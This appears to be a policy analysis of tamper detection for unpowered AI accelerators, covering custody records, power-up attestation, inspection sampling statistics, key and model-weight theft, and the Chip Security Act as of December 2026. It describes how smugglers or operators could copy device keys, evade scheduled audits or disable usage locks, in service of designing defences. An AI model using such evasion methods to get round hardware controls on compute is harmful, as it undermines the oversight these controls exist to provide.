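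A verifier could repeat the challenge every day for a week, then suspend the key and send someone to inspect the accelerator. It should record "no reply" separately from "failed reply", because an accelerator that doesn't reply has to be found before anyone can inspect it.

Licences should also stay valid through a network fault. Petrie suggests making them last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A long licence does not help someone who opens the chip while it is off, because the allowance returns to zero when the power comes back.

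### A worked example

An accelerator leaves the factory on day 0. Someone opens it on day 3, which destroys its enclosure key, and the buyer does not switch it on until day 60. If the verifier is online, the check fails within minutes, so the detection delay is 57 days.

If the data centre has no outside network and staff carry the results out once a month, the next collection might be on day 90. The delay is then

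$$D = 57 + 0 + 30 = 87 \text{ days}$$

with the few minutes for the measurement rounded to zero. What happens in the last 30 days depends on the lock. If the accelerator can't work until the verifier has accepted its reply, it stands idle for a month. That is expensive when the unit is intact, so an operator would probably want more frequent collections. If it can start work while its report waits, the attacker may have a month's use of an altered machine.

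Monthly reporting does nothing to shorten the first 57 days unless someone also switches the unit on in storage.

Suppose the person who opens the unit on day 3 also steals it and never connects it to the verifier. The power-up check never happens, so only the custody record can reveal the theft. In the table, delivery is due on day 45 and the first report on day 60, after which the verifier allows a week's grace.

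| Situation | Verifier learns on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, monthly checks under power in storage | Day 30 | 27 days |
| Delivered, online check at first power-up | Day 60 | 57 days |
| Delivered, results carried out monthly | Day 90 | 87 days |
| Stolen, site must confirm delivery | Day 45 | 42 days |
| Stolen, only the first report has a deadline | Day 67 | 64 days |
| Stolen, no deadline | Never | No limit |

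The verifier can detect that the stolen unit is missing, but not whether someone has opened it. It should assume the unit has been opened and cancel the key.

If the thief has copied the key, even the reporting deadline may not reveal the theft, because another machine can send a valid first report on day 60. The receiving site would still notice that no crate had arrived, unless its staff were involved. In that case the theft could stay hidden until an outside inspector counted the accelerators.

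Cancelling the key stops the stolen unit from passing later checks, but an ordinary accelerator can keep computing without the key. Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. The security blocks are designed to stop such a chip from starting work after its next power-up unless it receives a new licence.

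## Judging whether detection at next power-up is enough

In the worked example, an online verifier detected a break-in 57 days after it happened. Whether that is too late depends on what the attacker did. Someone who altered the accelerator's circuits has gained nothing yet, because the circuits don't run without power. If the accelerator stays locked until it passes its power-up check, the verifier can reject it before it does any work. But someone who copied a key could have been using it in another machine since the evening of the break-in.

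The answer therefore differs between the four purposes of governable hardware. It depends on what an intruder gains before the check, whether anyone can reverse the harm, and whether one breached unit puts others at risk.

### Proving where chips are

To hide that an accelerator has left its approved site, a smuggler needs a device at the site that answers location checks with the accelerator's key. The accelerator must also still work to be worth smuggling, which rules out attacks that read the key by grinding the chip away. The smuggler needs a less destructive method, such as probing a wire that carries the key, and has to repeat it on every accelerator because each has its own key.

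If an attacker copies an accelerator's key and uses it to fake location reports, the location record stays false until somebody discovers the copy. The maker can then cancel the key, but that doesn't recover the accelerator, and no location report since the break-in can be trusted. The stolen key does not weaken the location checks on other accelerators.

Most smugglers probably don't tamper with the accelerator, since they can keep it away from the verifier. Detection at next power-up is enough against them, as long as the verifier sets a deadline for that power-up. The strength of the key matters more if attackers learn to copy keys without ruining the chips.

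### Verifying workloads under an agreement

Suppose several countries agree to limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model, and each accelerator reports the work it does. An operator alters some accelerators in storage so that they will under-report. The operator gains nothing until those accelerators run, and each must pass a power-up check first, so if the check detects the alteration, it does so before any harm is done.

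An alteration is harder to deal with if the power-up check misses it and an inspector finds it months later. The verifier then has to discard that accelerator's reports back to the last inspection it trusts, and ask the operator to account for the work the accelerator has done since. Neither step can undo a forbidden training run that has already finished, so the acceptable delay depends on how long such a run would take. If it would take three months, a yearly inspection will probably come too late to stop it.

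One altered accelerator can falsify only its own reports, and a large training run needs thousands. Electricity use provides a rough cross-check. Data centres already meter it, as Ansari points out, but the meter can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. If 1,000 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 reported being idle while working at full power, the site would draw roughly a megawatt more than the reports implied. That is about 1% of the fleet's full-power use and could easily pass for normal variation.

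Accelerators that never join the reporting scheme are a separate problem. Petrie and Aarne propose a guarantee processor, an extra chip that monitors what an accelerator does and checks it against the agreed rules. If the maker adds this chip late in assembly, a thief can divert accelerators before they receive one, and they would work normally but report nothing. Petrie and Aarne note that building the guarantee processor into the main die would make this diversion harder. Otherwise, the custody record has to cover the accelerator's journey from the packaging plant to the place where it gets its guarantee processor.

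### Enforcing limits on future use

An operator who wants to escape a usage limit will attack the circuits that enforce it. If the attack succeeds while the power is off, the accelerator can then start without anyone's permission, even if it fails its power-up check or never reports. The verifier knows about the tampering but cannot stop the accelerator from running. Withholding the keys that let accelerators work together would help only if the operator had not also removed the need for those keys.

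Nobody can undo the computing that the accelerator has already done. Altering one accelerator does not directly weaken the others, but an operator who has learned how to do it can repeat the method, probably at lower cost each time. The security of the fleet then depends on how much labour and equipment it takes to alter each accelerator.

Detection can still support enforcement if the accelerator needs regular permission to work. Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that would stop an accelerator unless the maker or a regulator authorised it from time to time. The maker or regulator could require evidence that past use had followed the rules. The scheme needs no new hardware, but it relies on secure boot, which an attacker may be able to defeat with a voltage glitch.

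Ansari compares three hardware designs for counting an accelerator's operations, and they would cope differently with an unpowered interval:

- Ansari's concern about Petrie's security blocks is that they lie exposed across the whole chip surface, with no single boundary around them. But they start locked after every power-off, so they don't have to react to an intrusion at the time. An attacker has to disable enough of them on every chip.
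- A guarantee processor inside an enclosure is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure. If someone gets through the enclosure while the power is off, that one chip is all they need to defeat.
- NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that record operations and memory traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

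Detection at next power-up is not enough on its own to enforce a limit. The accelerator must also be locked so that it cannot work until an outside party releases it, and the owner must not be able to remove that lock cheaply.

### Protecting keys and model weights

A thief who copies a device key can sign false statements in that accelerator's name straight away. The custody record offers some protection at first, because if it shows that the genuine accelerator is in a crate, any new signature made with its key must come from a copy. A careful thief, though, would wait until the accelerator was due to be switched on. Cancelling the key makes later signatures useless, but the verifier may not be able to tell which earlier ones were genuine.

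Losing model weights is worse, because cancelling a key does not retrieve a copied model. An accelerator in a crate normally holds no weights, but a thief could use a device key copied from it to make another machine pass attestation, then receive weights meant for the genuine accelerator. The thief would still need to get that machine into the customer's system, perhaps with help from someone inside the data centre.

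A copied key may also expose old data. If a customer sent weights encrypted directly to the device key, anyone with the copied key and a recording of the transfer could decrypt them, even after the maker has cancelled the key. The customer can prevent this by using a temporary key for each session and destroying it afterwards.

A breach of one accelerator can expose the model used across the entire fleet, because every accelerator running that model uses the same weights. A copied signing key does less damage, since it lets the thief impersonate only one unit. For both kinds of secret, detection at next power-up only limits further harm. Preventing the theft requires a key that the break-in destroys.

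### What governance researchers recommend

Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, because an operator could not tamper with a large number of devices undetected. But for guarantees about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the rules.

Their reasoning depends on the kind of adversary. A covert adversary wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it, so the risk of discovery deters it. An overt adversary doesn't mind being discovered. For example, a government might keep to a limit for two years, then leave the agreement and remove the controls from every accelerator in the country. Inspectors would find plenty of evidence, but the evidence would not stop the accelerators from working.

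Petrie and Aarne's argument that tamper evidence is enough is hard to reconcile with another of their design goals, that nobody should be able to falsify a device's claims with a stolen key. A broken seal does not keep a key secret. If every accelerator has its own key, the problem is limited for workload reports, because a thief can use each stolen key to falsify only one unit's reports. Their conclusion therefore holds for large-scale cheating, but not when a single key protects something valuable.

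An unpowered accelerator cannot permanently disable itself in response to tampering once its stored energy runs out, and keeping it on standby power risks false triggers in transit. A lock that closes whenever the power goes off avoids both problems, but it must be very hard to remove.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has presented tamper-evident chips as a feasible next step. Its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, argued that leading chips already had many of the security features such a scheme would need. Aarne also co-wrote the flexible-guarantees report with Petrie, so the two recommendations are not independent.

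Tamper evidence is weakest against the smuggling that export controls are meant to stop. A seal or damaged cover is useful only if someone trustworthy examines it, and a smuggler's customer will not invite an inspector. The CNAS proposal makes more sense for accelerators that stay with known owners who have agreed to inspections.

On-chip mechanisms would also take years to have much effect. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that they would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar figure by allowing one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. That gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a maker starts.

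Ansari, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, rated on-chip mechanisms as having "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes existed. That is a good reason not to base a treaty on them.

However, a low rating for the whole category can hide large differences between its parts. No existing accelerator counts its own operations and resists a determined owner, but numbered seals, factory photographs, signed identity checks and battery-backed keys already exist, and the payment industry has used most of them for years. Combining them on an accelerator would still take engineering work, especially because of the heat, but a protected crate or security chip could be introduced before on-chip metering is reliable.

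Ansari grades protection by adversary, distinguishing commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. He argues that the right standard is assurance that tampering would leave evidence, as in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rather than hardware that nobody can break into. He also points out that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

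The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within a year if it would first need a step such as enrichment. A verifier could likewise base inspection intervals for accelerators on the time an operator would need to produce a forbidden model with altered hardware.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards works badly for secrets. The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount of material needed for a weapon, which is 8 kg for plutonium, and removing that much leaves a gap in the accounts. Copying a key or a model leaves the original in place, and a single copy may be enough for the attacker.

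Matching protection to the expected adversary is also difficult for hardware that changes hands. A maker that sells to an ordinary company may choose protection suited to a commercial adversary, but a state intelligence service could still reach the crate in a freight depot, or the company could resell the accelerator five years later. The maker cannot then add a mesh inside the package. It would be safer to choose physical protection for the most capable adversary likely to have access over the accelerator's life, and to adjust inspections to suit the current owner.

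### How many accelerators inspectors need to examine

Petrie and Aarne's argument about large-scale tampering is a statistical one. Suppose a share *p* of the fleet has been altered, an inspection catches an altered unit with probability *d*, and inspectors choose *n* units at random. The chance that they find at least one is approximately

$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

when *n* is a small part of the fleet. If 1% of the units are altered and inspections never miss an alteration, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspections catch only half of alterations, about 600 are needed for the same chance.

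The fleet's size hardly matters in these examples. If 1% of the accelerators are altered, 300 inspections are about as informative for a fleet of a million as for a fleet of 100,000. The inspections would take one inspector about eight weeks at an hour each.

Inspection is much less likely to detect tampering when the attacker needs only a few units. If ten accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 have been altered, 300 inspections have only a 3% chance of finding at least one. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance.

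| Altered units in a fleet of 100,000 | Inspections needed if none is missed | Inspections needed if half are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 5,900 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 51,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because inspecting the entire fleet would still give only a 50% chance of finding the one altered unit.

Each extra accelerator that an operator alters to gain computing power raises the risk of discovery. Meta used 16,384 accelerators to train Llama 3 405B. If an operator altered that many in a fleet of 100,000, 17 inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator altered only 100, 300 inspections would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one, but those 100 accelerators would need more than 160 times as long to do the same work. Even a one-in-four risk may deter the operator if the penalty is severe,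 such as losing access to new accelerators.

Stealing a secret, such as a model, is different because an attacker who has copied it from one accelerator gains little by breaching more. The attacker can therefore breach as few units as possible, which makes random inspection least likely to find a breached one.

Repeating the inspections improves the chance of detection, but only slowly. If inspectors examine a new random sample of 300 every month, their chance of finding at least one of ten altered units rises to about 66% over three years. A stolen model could have been in use for most of that time.

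These calculations also assume that inspectors' mistakes are independent. If there is a 50% chance that a method can't detect the attacker's technique at all, the chance of detection never exceeds 50%, however many accelerators the inspectors examine. A method that misses half of alterations at random is much better, because examining more altered units raises the chance of catching at least one. Inspectors can reduce the risk of missing every alteration by using different methods on different units, for example X-raying some and measuring the covers of others.

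The inspectors also have to choose the units themselves. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating hardware off site beforehand. An audit could also miss accelerators that are away for repair that day. Inspectors should draw their sample from the custody record rather than from the units on the data-centre floor, and insist on seeing any that are missing.

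A power-up check avoids much of the sampling problem because it covers every accelerator that reports. If the check has an independent 50% chance of catching each altered unit, it will find at least one of ten 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who has learned to evade it on one accelerator can probably evade it on all ten, so random physical inspections are worth keeping as a separate test. Neither method solves the problem of a copied secret, because even a power-up check that is nearly certain to detect the break-in may run weeks after the theft.

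### US law and location checks in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal on this subject, was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In July, a news item republished in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators would include it and two other chip export measures in a package of changes to their version of that bill.

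By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed before joining the defence package, which Congress might release within days.

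The final wording could still differ from earlier drafts. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) set out a detailed version in June as a proposed addition to the House defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip. Acceptable methods include audits at the customer's site, location checks over a network, and statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for.

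No provision in Huizenga's amendment deals specifically with tampering while a chip has no power. Some would cover part of the problem indirectly:

- A company that vouches for its chips would have to keep continuous, secure control over them, including their operation and disposal. It would have to carry out repairs itself or supervise them directly. This is the closest the amendment comes to a custody rule for downtime.
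- On-site audits would take place at the customer's approved destination. They could cover spares in a storage cage there, but not a crate in a freight depot.
- Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require distributors and others in the supply chain to supply information for it. The amendment would not oblige Commerce to keep this record.
- Commerce could require companies to report evidence of tampering. In the committee version that Rehman quotes, the final rule had to include such a requirement. In Huizenga's amendment, it "may" include one.

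The amendment also would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It would therefore do little to enforce usage limits, and it would not push makers to add the meshes, batteries or enclosures that could protect an unpowered accelerator.

Stronger requirements could come later. Within two years of enactment, Commerce would have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale. That estimate would be useful because the cost per unit largely determines whether large-scale tampering is worthwhile. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require new mechanisms. If the act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the improved ones as late as December 2030.

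NVIDIA has started to act before the law requires it. On 30 November 2026, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It uses server-reported data and communication delays to estimate whether they are at approved sites (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Both come from running machines, so an accelerator in a crate can provide neither.

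Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not given a start date. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to detect an accelerator's move from Malaysia to mainland China, but not a trip to a laboratory across town, where somebody could open it and return it the following week.

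NVIDIA will also send inspectors to customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). These visits could cover some of what the software misses, especially if the inspectors also count spares and examine units recently returned from repair.

A buyer or regulator who wants rules for unpowered accelerators could put the payment industry's custody clauses into a contract without waiting for Congress.

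### Minimum protection for each purpose

The table assumes that each accelerator has its own device key and that someone the owner does not control keeps the custody record. NVIDIA's current design could meet the requirements in the first row if the verifier added the deadlines and delivery checks. The other rows need hardware or procedures that NVIDIA's white paper does not describe.

| Purpose | Is detection at next power-up enough? | Minimum protection for an unpowered unit |
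|---|---|---|
| Proving location | Yes, if the first report has a deadline | Confirmed delivery and a key that attackers cannot copy without ruining the chip. If they can, a key that a break-in destroys. |
| Verifying workloads | Yes, if every unit passes a check before it works | A cover that records intrusions, factory measurements that the verifier holds, and random physical inspections. |
| Enforcing limits on an owner who fears discovery | Only together with a lock | A lock that closes whenever the power goes off and opens only with outside permission, plus a cover that records attempts to remove it. |
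| Enforcing limits on an owner who will tamper openly | No | A lock built into so much of the die that removing it costs more than the accelerator is worth, or standby power with permanent disablement. |
| Protecting signing keys | No, although cancelling the key limits the harm | A key that a break-in destroys, either in battery-backed memory or derived from the enclosure. |
| Protecting model weights | No | No readable weights or stored decryption keys on the unit, and a device key that a break-in destroys. The customer sends weights only after the unit passes its check. |
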